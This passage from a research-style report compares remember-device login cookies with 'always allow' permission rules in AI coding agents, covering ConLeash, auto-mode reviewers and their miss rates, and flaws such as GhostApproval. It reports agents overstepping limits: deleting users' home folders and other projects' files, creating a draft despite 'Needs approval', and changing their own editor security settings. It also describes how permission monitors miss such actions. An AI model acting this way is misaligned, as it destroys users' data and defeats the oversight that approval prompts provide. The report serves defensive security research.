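A seven-day cookie saves this user about an hour a year compared with no cookie. Extending the period from 30 days to a year saves roughly two minutes and lets a stolen copy work twelve times as long. A site with anything valuable behind the login probably has little reason to choose the longer period.

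### Cheaper remedies

Wang and colleagues recommend that a remember-device cookie expire within a few days. The server has to enforce this limit, and some login services leave that to their customers. According to AWS's *Working with user devices in your user pool*, an app that uses Amazon's login service Cognito must change a device's status to "not remembered" when the period ends. If the developer forgets this step, the device is in effect permanently exempt from 2FA.

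Patat and Sabt also recommend that sites cancel every remembered device when the user changes the password or removes a security key. None of the five services they tested did so in both cases. They also suggest telling users whenever a site remembers a new device. This message could reach the victim before the thief first uses the cookie, whereas an alert about a new login arrives when the thief is already in the account.

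Combining well-chosen signals is probably the most useful of the easy remedies. Wang and colleagues suggest adding fingerprints, the visitor's IP address and location, and behaviour such as login frequency. Given what Lin and colleagues found, a fingerprint adds little protection against phishing, while checking for a previously used IP address adds a lot. Strict address checks will bother people who travel or change networks, but websites can still use them at login because a false alarm only means entering one extra code. But an agent product that asked again after every small change in circumstances would soon bring back the approval fatigue that made people choose "always allow".

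### Device-bound sessions in Chrome

None of these measures stops someone from copying the cookie. Patat and Sabt proposed replacing it with a key pair that the browser would create when the user chose to be remembered. At the next login, the browser would sign a fresh challenge, much as a security key does, but without requiring a touch. They considered it hard to make sure the key worked only on the original computer, and left that problem open.

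Chrome can now do this for sessions with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), which tie a session to a key in the computer's security chip. DBSC reached the public version of Chrome for Windows in April 2026. Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction in session theft" for the sessions it protects, but give no figure. DBSC also covers personal Google accounts, and according to Google Workspace, neither users nor administrators can switch it off.

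As Google describes it, DBSC does not protect remember-device cookies. Google's original announcement, *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions*, presents DBSC as a defence against cookie theft after login. In the developer guide, *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, Rubery has the site start the protection once the user has logged in, and the cookie in his example is the session token. The W3C draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), leaves secure sign-in to another standard, WebAuthn, and describes DBSC as "protecting users after sign-in".

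If a site accepts a remember-device cookie alone in place of the 2FA code, a thief who has the password and a copy of the cookie can log in and start a new session. If the site also uses DBSC, Chrome then ties that session to the thief's computer.

A site could probably use DBSC to protect its remember-device cookie too. The draft does not tie DBSC to logins and lets each site name the cookies it wants to bind, so a site could keep a second bound session going after the user logs out. Google's documentation does not describe that use. Some business products already check the device during sign-in. Cognito can authenticate a remembered device before letting the user skip the second factor, and Okta's *Device-Bound Single Sign-On* describes a login that is tied to the security chip of a company-registered computer and also reduces the number of prompts.

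DBSC has gaps even for session cookies. Websites have to add support for it, and on a computer without secure key storage the session uses ordinary cookies. *Introducing dbsc.dev*, by the security researcher Helme, lists Chrome as the only browser with support, on Windows and more recently on macOS, though Helme expects the list to go out of date quickly. Failures can also be hard to spot. Helme's *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* describes two bugs that turned bound sessions back into ordinary ones while everything seemed to be working.

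Binding also does not stop an attacker who is still on the user's machine. W3C says DBSC will not prevent this, because malware can probably still use the key on the machine even though it cannot take the key elsewhere. Likewise, tying an always-allow rule to one machine would not stop an agent on that machine from emailing the wrong file.

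## Replays of agent sessions under always-allow rules

Researchers can find out what an always-allow rule lets through by recording an agent at work, replaying its tool calls against the rule, and counting the calls that the user probably never meant to approve. Li and colleagues did this in May 2026 while testing their permission system, ConLeash (short for "consent leash"). ConLeash sits between an agent and its MCP servers and checks each call before it runs.

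In their sales-folder example, a permanently allowed search tool ended up searching the user's whole home folder. With ConLeash the same session goes differently:

1. The agent wants to search the sales folder. The prompt offers several scopes, such as the current file or the whole folder, and the user picks the folder.
2. More searches in the sales folder run without a prompt.
3. The agent tries to search the home folder. The approval does not reach that far, so the user gets a new prompt. Suppose the user says yes.
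4. The agent compresses a sensitive file from the home folder and tries to email the archive to an outsider. ConLeash blocks the email without asking.

ConLeash blocks step four because of a rule the user wrote in plain English before starting: "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". Li and colleagues call this kind of rule an invariant, and no later approval can override it. Compressing the file does not get around the rule, because ConLeash marks sensitive data and carries the mark over to copies and archives. It also marks the output of any program the agent runs, since it cannot predict what an arbitrary program will do.

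### A containment check by hand

ConLeash describes every tool call in four parts:

- **Input location:** where the data comes from, such as one file, the surrounding folder, or anywhere on the computer.
- **Output destination:** where the data goes, such as the agent's own working memory or the public internet.
- **Sensitivity:** whether the data carries the "sensitive" mark.
- **Effects:** what the call does, such as reading, writing, deleting or running a program.

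It stores each approval in the same form. A new call runs without a prompt only if every part of it lies within the matching part of an earlier approval. If the call is (*i*, *o*, *t*, *E*) and the approval is (*i′*, *o′*, *t′*, *E′*), the condition is

*i* ⊑ *i′* and *o* ⊑ *o′* and *t* ⊆ *t′* and *E* ⊆ *E′*,

where ⊑ means "is the same as or lies inside". A file lies inside its folder, for example, and the folder lies inside the computer's disk.

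Suppose a user has approved reading ordinary files in the folder of project A. The agent then makes two calls with the same file tool:

| Part | Earlier approval | Read one file in project A | Delete a folder in project B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input location | Project A's folder | Inside | Outside |
| Output destination | The agent's working memory | Same | Makes no difference |
| Sensitivity | Ordinary | Same | Same |
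| Effects | Read | Same | Outside |
| Result | | Runs | Prompts the user |

The delete differs from the approved read in both action and location, and either difference would be enough to trigger a prompt. If the user had approved reading anywhere on the computer, the location would match, but the delete would still trigger a prompt because it isn't a read. An always-allow rule for the file tool compares only the tool's name, which is the same in both calls, so the delete would run without a prompt.

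The location categories are coarse. A project's source code and its passwords may both count as "in this project", so ConLeash can also save a path pattern, such as everything under `/project/src/`. If several saved rules cover a call, the most specific one applies. If the most specific rules conflict, ConLeash prompts the user.

A language model (Claude Sonnet 4) fills in the four parts from the tool's description and arguments, and an ordinary logic program then compares them with the saved rules. The comparison always gives the same answer for the same four-part description, but the model can get that description wrong. Li and colleagues report an overhead of 8.2 milliseconds per call, but this covers only the comparison, and the model takes another 4.69 seconds. In a session of 29 calls, the average in their recordings, the delay would total more than two minutes, although they expect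 that preparing and storing the four-part descriptions in advance would remove most of it.

### Fifty recorded sessions

The recordings came from six developers at two companies who used the Copilot agent in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, for their daily work. The 50 sessions contained 1,435 calls to tools on seven MCP servers, including ones for controlling a browser, working with files and using GitHub. Li and colleagues labelled 291 of the calls as boundary crossings and replayed the sessions through four permission systems.

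| Permission system | Crossings flagged, out of 291 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow, for a whole server | 0 | 0% |
| Always allow, for one tool | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 6 | 2.1% |
| ConLeash | 278 | 95.5% |

The two zeros would appear with any recordings, because a rule that checks only a tool's name cannot flag later calls to that tool once the user has allowed it. The 291 calls that crossed a boundary are more informative. They make up about one call in five, or nearly six per session.

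Li and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the real sessions, which makes ConLeash's score hard to judge, since a system that prompted the user on every call would catch all 291 crossings. In their synthetic benchmark, ConLeash needlessly stopped 1.7% of harmless calls. At that rate, it would stop about 19 of the 1,144 harmless calls here. The crossings it flagged would alone add between five and six prompts a session, compared with about 29 if the user had to approve every call.

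A larger problem is that the researchers labelled the crossings themselves, using the same four-part definition that ConLeash enforces. The 95.5% therefore mostly measures how well a language model applies that definition. Asking the six developers which calls they would have objected to might have produced a quite different list. The count also depends on what the developers were assumed to have approved at the start of each session, which the paper does not specify. A broader initial approval would leave fewer calls outside it.

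Copilot's approval prompts have become narrower. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, a user can now permanently allow terminal commands that begin a certain way, one web host, or one file or folder, with separate approvals for reading and editing. Allowing a folder allows the whole code repository around it, if there is one. But users can still approve any MCP tool by name or trust every tool on a server at once, and all the calls in the replay went to MCP tools.

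### The auto mode replay

The model that reviews actions in auto mode approved 1,428 of the 1,435 recorded calls. Of the seven it denied, one was a false alarm and six were crossings. All six crossings were obviously dangerous commands, such as one that shuts down every program matching a search term. In one session, auto mode allowed an agent that had been working on project A to delete a folder in project B.

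Li and colleagues do not treat this as a defect. They say auto mode checks for actions that are risky in themselves and approves broad categories such as "local file operations", so it was never designed to track the limits of a user's approval.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewing model that checks shell commands, calls to outside tools and file operations outside the current project. File changes inside the project skip this review. The model uses the user's messages and the agent's tool calls to judge whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, and it let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission for the new action.

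The two tests counted different things, so their miss rates of 17% and 98% don't contradict each other. Each of Anthropic's 52 actions was bad enough that an employee refused it or somebody flagged it afterwards. The 291 crossings include any call outside an earlier boundary, however harmless.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks that were clear about the goal but vague about the target or the risk. They examined 253 actions that changed something and found that the permission gate missed 81.0% of the unsafe ones. More than a third of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which the reviewing model never saw. Among the 160 actions it did see, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

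*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test of whether a more capable reviewer would fix the problem. The team ran the same 128 tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, each with its own form of automated review. The reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the task's scope. Claude Code's reviewer blocked 46% of those actions and 37% of the legitimate ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

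Swapping in a stronger model from the same company did not help Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but the stronger model had refused to answer every request for a closer look, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In another set of tasks, the stronger model blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions, compared with 23 for the usual model.

The reviewers were missing information about what the user wanted. In one task the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers, without mentioning whose files. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's, and the reviewer approves. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the limit that made them out of scope appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, such as which owner's files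 the agent could delete, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With limits stated | Legitimate actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the agents redid the whole tasks with the limits stated, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

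These sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they covered exactly the right cases, some of which ordinary users would forget. Codex also approved some actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because it judged that the damage would be small or reversible. Automated review is also inconsistent. The same 24 Claude Code actions produced 13, 10 and 16 misses in three rounds of judging, which is why the table shows 67% where the first round gave 54%.

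Still, the size of the improvement supports ConLeash's main idea of recording what the user's approval covered.

The replay tested the spring 2026 version of auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes later improvements, including a check on whether the destination of a code upload is public, and says the mode became the default on several plans from August 14. Auto mode also sets aside any saved rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Yang and colleagues tested a version released after those changes, so the difficulty with unstated limits persisted after they were made.

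### The 984 synthetic sessions

Real sessions include only what the developers happened to do that week, so Li and colleagues built a more systematic test, ConsentBench. It has 984 short sequences of tool calls on 13 MCP servers, such as Slack and Gmail. A language model wrote the sequences and the researchers checked them. The agent stays within the user's approval in 203 sequences, crosses a boundary in 640, and breaks an invariant in 141.

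ConLeash flagged all 1,440 boundary-crossing calls and decided 98.2% of all 3,538 calls correctly. It did less well on complete sequences, especially those that used several servers:

| Type of sequence | Every call decided correctly: one server | Every call decided correctly: several servers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays within the approval | 100% | 85.0% |
| Agent crosses a boundary | 97.0% | 84.0% |
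| Agent breaks an invariant | 86.4% | 73.9% |

The user would have seen at least one needless prompt in six of the 40 harmless sequences that used several servers. These prompts appeared because the language model sometimes described a later call to a tool more strictly than the call the user had approved. The failures on invariants were mostly due to the limited vocabulary of ConLeash's rule language. For example, ConLeash could not enforce "never add external attendees to calendar events" because the language had no way to separate company email addresses from outside ones.

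The perfect score on crossings is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers determined the correct answer for each call by simulating ConLeash's own decision procedure. If that procedure puts a boundary where no user would care about one, the answer key will have the same boundary. The benchmark tests whether the language model can turn a call into the right four parts, but not whether those parts capture what people mean when they click "Always Allow".

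### Sixteen people and their prompts

The user study comes closer to answering that question. Sixteen people, recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, each spent about an hour on nine tasks. Six of the tasks were replayed from recordings, three with an ordinary prompt (Allow, Deny, Always Allow) and three with ConLeash. In four of these six, the agent does what the user asked and then takes actions the user didn't ask for. In one, it fixes a bug and then reads a file containing a secret key. In another, it emails a project update to a customer and then sends confidential revenue figures to two outsiders.

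Participants chose "always allow" for 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. They were more willing to give a lasting permission when they could limit it, and those permissions let 41.9% of tool calls under ConLeash run without a prompt. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference.

In the last three tasks, participants wrote their own invariants and then worked with a live agent. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 invariants. The other three, including "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to enforce.

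The results leave out how often participants refused the bad calls. ConLeash can prompt the user at a crossing, but if the user clicks "Allow", the agent still reads the secret key. In the earlier model of added harm, that outcome depends on the miss rate, and the participants' habits were not encouraging. Before the study, only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

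The study was also small, with 16 participants, and a researcher joined every session by video call, which may have nudged some participants towards the researchers' own system, ConLeash. All 16 said they would trust ConLeash over auto mode if the two disagreed, but in the case they were shown, ConLeash would ask the user and auto mode would go ahead, so trusting ConLeash was the cautious answer.

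In the questionnaire at the end, participants read four short stories in which an "Always Allow" results in something the user did not intend, such as a permission to read leading to a deletion. Most had not expected this to be possible, and the median level of concern was 5 out of 5 for every story. The concern is no surprise, because the researchers picked stories with bad endings. But the fact that most did not expect these outcomes suggests that people intend "always allow" to cover less than it does in the product.

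### From crossings to harm

Most of the 291 crossings were probably harmless. For example, a developer who asks an agent to copy a component from project B into project A causes a crossing, but an intended one. Li and colleagues did not grade the crossings by damage, so a harm rate can't be calculated from their recordings. Sessions averaged nearly six crossings, so if one crossing in 100 did real damage, a developer with always-allow rules would run into a damaging call roughly every 17 sessions. At one in 1,000, it would be roughly every 172 sessions.

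Anthropic's figures suggest that serious damage is much rarer than crossings. The company had a model grade the worst harm in each of a set of Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The scale ran from 0 to 10, with deleting rows from a live company database counting as 7. Harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic has an interest in how auto mode compares, and a model did the grading. But more than nine in ten sessions contained no such harm, even though all of them already looked suspicious.

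*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how often agents overreach when given innocent tasks, for example by deleting unrelated files or an old backup of login details. Claude Code never overreached when the request spelled out what it was allowed to do, but it did in 17.1% of the same scenarios when that statement was removed. A user who clicks "Always Allow" on a tool's name hasn't spelled out any limits either. The rate in everyday work may be lower, since the benchmark was designed to catch this behaviour.

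The breadth of the saved rule also affects how many crossings go unseen. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly approvals accumulate in four coding agents. They worked through a series of ordinary tasks, saved the approvals, and checked what share of new actions that would normally need a prompt could run without one.

| Agent | What a saved approval matches | New actions that run without a prompt |
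|---|---|---|
| Goose | The tool's name | 100% after one task |
| Gemini CLI | The command's name | 12% after one task, 44% after two, 84% after 64 |
| Codex | The first words of the command | 12% after 64 tasks |
| OpenCode | The exact command | 11% after 64 tasks |

The zeros in the ConLeash replay apply to rules like Goose's, under which a single task can permanently end the prompts. Li and colleagues did not replay their sessions under rules like those in Codex, which would presumably have stopped many of the crossings. Users can remove much of that protection by writing broad rules themselves. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing any command.

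All of this assumes that nobody is attacking the user. Saved approvals matter more when there is an attacker. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, saved approvals raised the success rate of prompt injection attacks by up to 35.1 percentage points, although the attacks almost never worked on two of the six models.

### No stolen cookie

In the replay, the developer's own agent deleted a folder in project B without using a stolen cookie or password. An always-allow rule for the file tool would have authorized the deletion, so a security team looking for signs of a break-in would have found none.

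A short time limit, which helps against stolen cookies, would probably not have helped here. The agent moved from one project to the other within a single session, so even a permission that expired at the end of the day could have covered the deletion. The developer would have had no reason to cancel the permission until the folder was gone. The product would have had to check which folder the agent was about to delete to catch the deletion beforehand.

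## Failures and limits found in agents that people use

Developers sometimes report publicly that an agent has deleted or overwritten their files. Most of these reports come from everyday use, but they leave out damage that nobody noticed or bothered to describe. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026.

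### Where the 290 reports came from

The researchers took 205 of the reports from GitHub, where users report problems to a product's developers. The others came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and a US government database of security flaws (11). They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the reports they kept, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack, and 83 a weakness that nobody had shown to cause harm.

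To identify causes, the researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then checked the agent's work. A report could have several causes. Model errors contributed to 168 reports, failures in the surrounding product to 218, and problems with the user's review of the agent's actions to 105. Of those 105, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information, with six involving both.

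A prompt can be uninformative even when it shows the whole command. For example, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but a "yes" covers whatever code the script contains. When a user asks Codex to replace one word in a file outside the project, Codex shows a dense line of shell script and offers not to ask again about `sed -i`, a command that rewrites files. If the user accepts, Codex can later use `sed -i` to rewrite other files without asking.

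The rate of harm per tool call cannot be calculated from these reports, because nobody counted the calls that went well. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Copilot in 28, but that may only be because more Claude Code users post on GitHub.

The same problem affects the 80 reports of automatic approval, which are 28% of the total. Even if the reports were a fair sample of everything that goes wrong, they would not show whether automatic approval is riskier without knowing what share of all sessions used it. If 10% of sessions did, those sessions would be about 3.4 times as likely as the others to lead to a report. If half did, they would be only about 0.4 times as likely.

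The reports are better evidence of how bad the damage can get. Where the outcome was known, 40% of reports involved permanent loss of some or all of the data, and 31% involved damage that was easy to undo. In 42% of the reports of harm or a demonstrated attack, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on.

### Approving everything and approving one tool

The 80 reports do not measure the risk of always-allow rules either. Zhong and colleagues describe this group in terms of "YOLO mode" (from "you only live once"), a setting that lets every action run without a prompt. They say users accept the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

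An always-allow rule usually starts with a tool call the user has seen, and other tools still trigger prompts. YOLO mode also covers tools the user has never seen the agent use. An always-allow rule is like ticking "remember this device" at login, while YOLO mode is closer to switching 2FA off. The difference shrinks as a rule gets broader, and a rule that allows any shell command comes close to YOLO mode because the shell can do almost anything on the computer.

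Another 52 reports describe filters that checked a command's text but failed to account for what the command would do. Such a filter may block one way of deleting a file but miss another, or allow a command that becomes harmful with different arguments. These filters can be built into a product or added by users, so the 52 reports are not a count of failed always-allow rules. But the rules that users save for shell commands usually match text too, so they have the same weakness.

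One Cursor user switched off the product's delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The setting applied to every file, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### A home folder deleted without a prompt

In summer 2026 Matt Shumer, an AI investor and startup founder, reported that Codex had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, Codex was running a cleanup task in a high-autonomy mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A helper agent, whose job was to review, got the home folder's location wrong and ran the deletion.

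OpenAI investigated "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said most happened in full access mode, with both the sandbox and automated review off (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the model usually tried to change the setting that tells programs where the home folder is, so that it pointed to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

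Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes Sottiaux as saying that OpenAI does not want the system to behave this way even in full access mode. He did not blame the users. He said such deletions happen "extremely rarely", but his statement doesn't include the number of sessions, which is needed to calculate a rate.

OpenAI later changed Codex to check the target of a deletion before carrying it out, according to Renascence's *OpenAI fixes Codex bug that deleted user files without consent*. The company also removed a way that full access mode could turn on by accident, so some users may have been in that mode without choosing it.

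Shumer's case is evidence about blanket approval. If he had saved always-allow rules only for running tests and searching files, deleting his home folder would still have triggered a prompt, and he would probably have refused. But an always-allow rule for the delete command would have allowed the deletion, just as full access mode did. Remember-device cookies have no equivalent to this case, because nobody stole or forged anything and the agent was working for the right person.

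### Taking a permission back

Michael and Roesner tested what control users have over permissions in five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode, and Codex. They gave the chatbots access to a test Gmail account and the desktop agents access to a folder. They then assigned tasks under each available setting, withdrew the access, and checked whether the agent could still do them.

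The clearest failure was that Cowork kept its folder access in reopened sessions, although its warning had suggested that the permission would end when the user started a new task. The two researchers found no way to remove the access permanently except through the operating system, if it offers such a control, or by uninstalling the app.

Google's remember-device cookie likewise still worked after a user signed the device out from the account's device list. But a thief can use a stolen cookie at any time, while Cowork's old permission does nothing until somebody reopens the session. The main danger is that a user returns to an old conversation weeks later and has forgotten what Cowork can delete there.

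Users of the Claude chatbot can set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026, and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who had chosen to approve each call was not given the chance. The failure did not involve a remembered approval, so an audit of saved permissions would not have revealed it.

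ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote machine, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. A user who was used to the prompts in chat mode would have lost them by switching to agent mode.

Most of the commercial agents let users change permissions later, but only six of the 21 research systems in the survey clearly allow this. Two of those six allow it only between sessions, so a user who notices a mistake halfway through a long task has to end the session to correct the permission.

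A walkthrough like this can show that a product behaved a certain way on a certain date, but not how many users had the problem. The researchers also could not see the five agents' code, so they inferred the rules from what the agents did. The findings may go out of date quickly, as the later changes to Codex show. The paper's revised text cites news articles from September 2026 but mentions no fix for Cowork or for the "Needs approval" setting.

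### Approvals that outlived a change

Security researchers also look for flaws before anyone complains. A disclosed flaw is good evidence that some version of a product could fail in a certain way, but it does not show that anyone was harmed.

Some flaws let an approval stay valid after the thing the user approved has changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's list of software flaws, describes one in Cursor. If a user approved a harmless MCP server, the approval still applied after somebody replaced the server's configuration with a malicious one.

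Check Point Research reported the flaw to Cursor on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released an update 13 days later. In Check Point's tests of the new version, any change to the configuration, even an added space, triggered a new prompt.

The cookie counterpart is a stale token, one that a website still accepts when it should not. A time limit, the usual remedy for stale cookies, would not have helped much here, because an attacker could change the configuration an hour after the user approved it. Cursor's fix binds the approval to the exact text the user accepted. This works well for a configuration file that rarely changes, but less well for shell commands, whose options change constantly.

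Binding also fails if the product never checks it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI that AIR Security disclosed in September 2026. Marketplaces for plugins (add-ons for an agent) can tie each plugin to a reviewed version, but the four agents never checked that the code they installed matched that version. The websites that wrote an expiry date into a cookie but never enforced it made a similar mistake. In the plugin case, the marketplace's reviewers gave the approval, though users who installed a plugin relied on it.

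### Permissions that nobody granted

Agents have also changed their own security settings. Zhong and colleagues cite three reports in which an agent changed those of the editor it was working in, and they attribute this to products that let the agent write to any file in the project.

This is like a forged token, because the product has a permission on record that the user never gave. A website can prevent forgery by using cookie values that nobody can guess. Forgery is harder to prevent in an agent product, because its settings are often ordinary files on the same computer the agent is working on, so it matters where those files are kept. Codex's rules, for example, are in the home folder, so its default sandbox should stop the agent from changing them until the user lets a command run outside the sandbox.

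A product can also apply its own rules incorrectly. *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists five security advisories from one week in October 2026. In each case, the product decided whether to ask the user by checking something other than what it then ran. Mistral's Vibe could let a hidden command through its approval check. Roo Code could automatically approve a forbidden command. Junie CLI and ZCode could start or connect to MCP servers specified in somebody else's project.

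The failures in Vibe and Roo Code again most closely resemble cookie forgery, as at the website that accepted a cookie from the attacker's own account. A coding agent makes much the same mistake if it applies a valid rule for one command to a different command.

Updates fix the flaw in four of the five products. Vibe's update came out on September 12, a month before the advisory. Roo Code's developers have ended the project, so every version still has the flaw, and Cornelißen advises Roo Code users to switch to another product.

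### When the prompt names the wrong file

In the flaws described so far, a product stored or checked approvals badly. In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* described a failure at the moment of approval. In six coding assistants, an edit that seemed to affect a harmless project file could change a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. In the worst case, an attacker could take control of the machine.

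| Product | What the user saw | Vendor's response by July 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the harmless file name | Fixed on May 22 |
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button after the change | Fixed on May 27 |
| Cursor | A proposed edit with the harmless file name | Fixed on June 5 |
| Augment | No prompt | Acknowledged the report, no fix announced |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons after the change | Acknowledged the report, no fix announced |
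| Claude Code | A prompt with the harmless file name | Rejected the report, later said a warning already existed |

Only Antigravity, Cursor and Claude Code showed a prompt before the change. In Claude Code, the model's written reasoning identified the real file, but the prompt showed only the harmless name.

Anthropic told Wiz that the case "falls outside our current threat model". It pointed out that users must confirm they trust a folder before starting Claude Code in it, and that the user in this scenario had also approved the edit.

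This argument has some force. An agent working in a malicious folder can do damage in many other ways, such as running the project's tests, and no prompt can warn about all of them. But trusting a folder is a single approval that covers a great deal, and people often give it before they have read what is in the folder. A later prompt is supposed to help them catch what they missed. If that prompt names the wrong file, the user's second approval adds almost no protection beyond the first.

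Anthropic seems to have seen the value of a better prompt. On July 7 it told Wiz that a warning about such files had shipped in version 2.1.32 on February 5, nine days before Wiz sent its report. However, Wiz lists version 2.1.42 as affected and does not explain the discrepancy in its post. Both companies say Claude Code now has the warning.

Wiz recommends that products work out a file's real location before showing the prompt, clearly mark any change outside the project, and never write to the disk before the user has agreed. These measures improve the prompt, so they help only users who still see it. An always-allow rule for file changes would skip the new warning too, unless the product made an exception for files outside the project.

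With a flaw like this, even a careful user will miss nearly every harmful edit, because it looks the same as a harmless one. An always-allow rule would have added little risk from these edits while the flaw was open. It adds more risk in the products that now show the real file, because a prompt there gives the user a better chance to refuse a harmful edit.

Remember-device cookies have no equivalent of GhostApproval. A one-time code does not approve a particular action, so the login page has no description of an action that could be wrong.

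## How well people judge permission prompts

An always-allow rule removes only as much protection as the prompts it replaces would have given. In the earlier calculation of added harm, that protection depends on the miss rate, which is the share of harmful requests that people approve when asked. In experiments published in 2026, the miss rate ranged from about 25% to 86%, depending on who was judging, what the prompt showed, and how rare the harmful requests were.

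### A day with an overhelpful assistant

Standing rules let people decide calmly, in advance, what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether such rules help protect against overreach, using 113 people in the US who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, errands and an airport trip. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were part of the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

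One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a language model let some actions run and passed the others to the participant. Before the day began, people in the third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

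| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on rules and prompts | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

In Yan's adjusted figures, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than automated review. The second difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed most of the required actions in all three groups, so the weaker protection did not make it much more useful.

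Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They approved two-thirds of the overreach actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules.

| Overreach action | Approved when prompted: per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
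|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

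Nearly everybody approved the call to the airport, presumably because it seemed harmless. Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's tasks did not require it, whether or not the participant minded, so some approvals of overreach are not really mistakes. Excluding the airport call, the per-action group approved 32% of the overreach and the standing-rules group approved 61%.

Other approvals look like lapses by the participants' own standards. Yan had asked them beforehand what the assistant should do in cases like these. In 56 cases, a participant in the standing-rules group answered "never" but later wrote an "ask" rule, so the action triggered a prompt. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

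The experiment doesn't show why people who had written rules approved more. They saw prompts only for actions they had marked "ask", so the strictest people are missing from some of the percentages in the last column. That can't fully explain the difference, because the group blocked less overreach even counting everything its "never" rules stopped. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control.

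People also made every decision behind the 53.9% figure for automated review, because the model referred all seven overreach actions to them. It let eight routine actions run without asking, which should have left participants more attention for the rest. They did spend longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds compared with 8 in the per-action group, but they approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40%. Removing routine prompts did not help these participants catch more overreach, though 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone.

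### Ten "allow" rules

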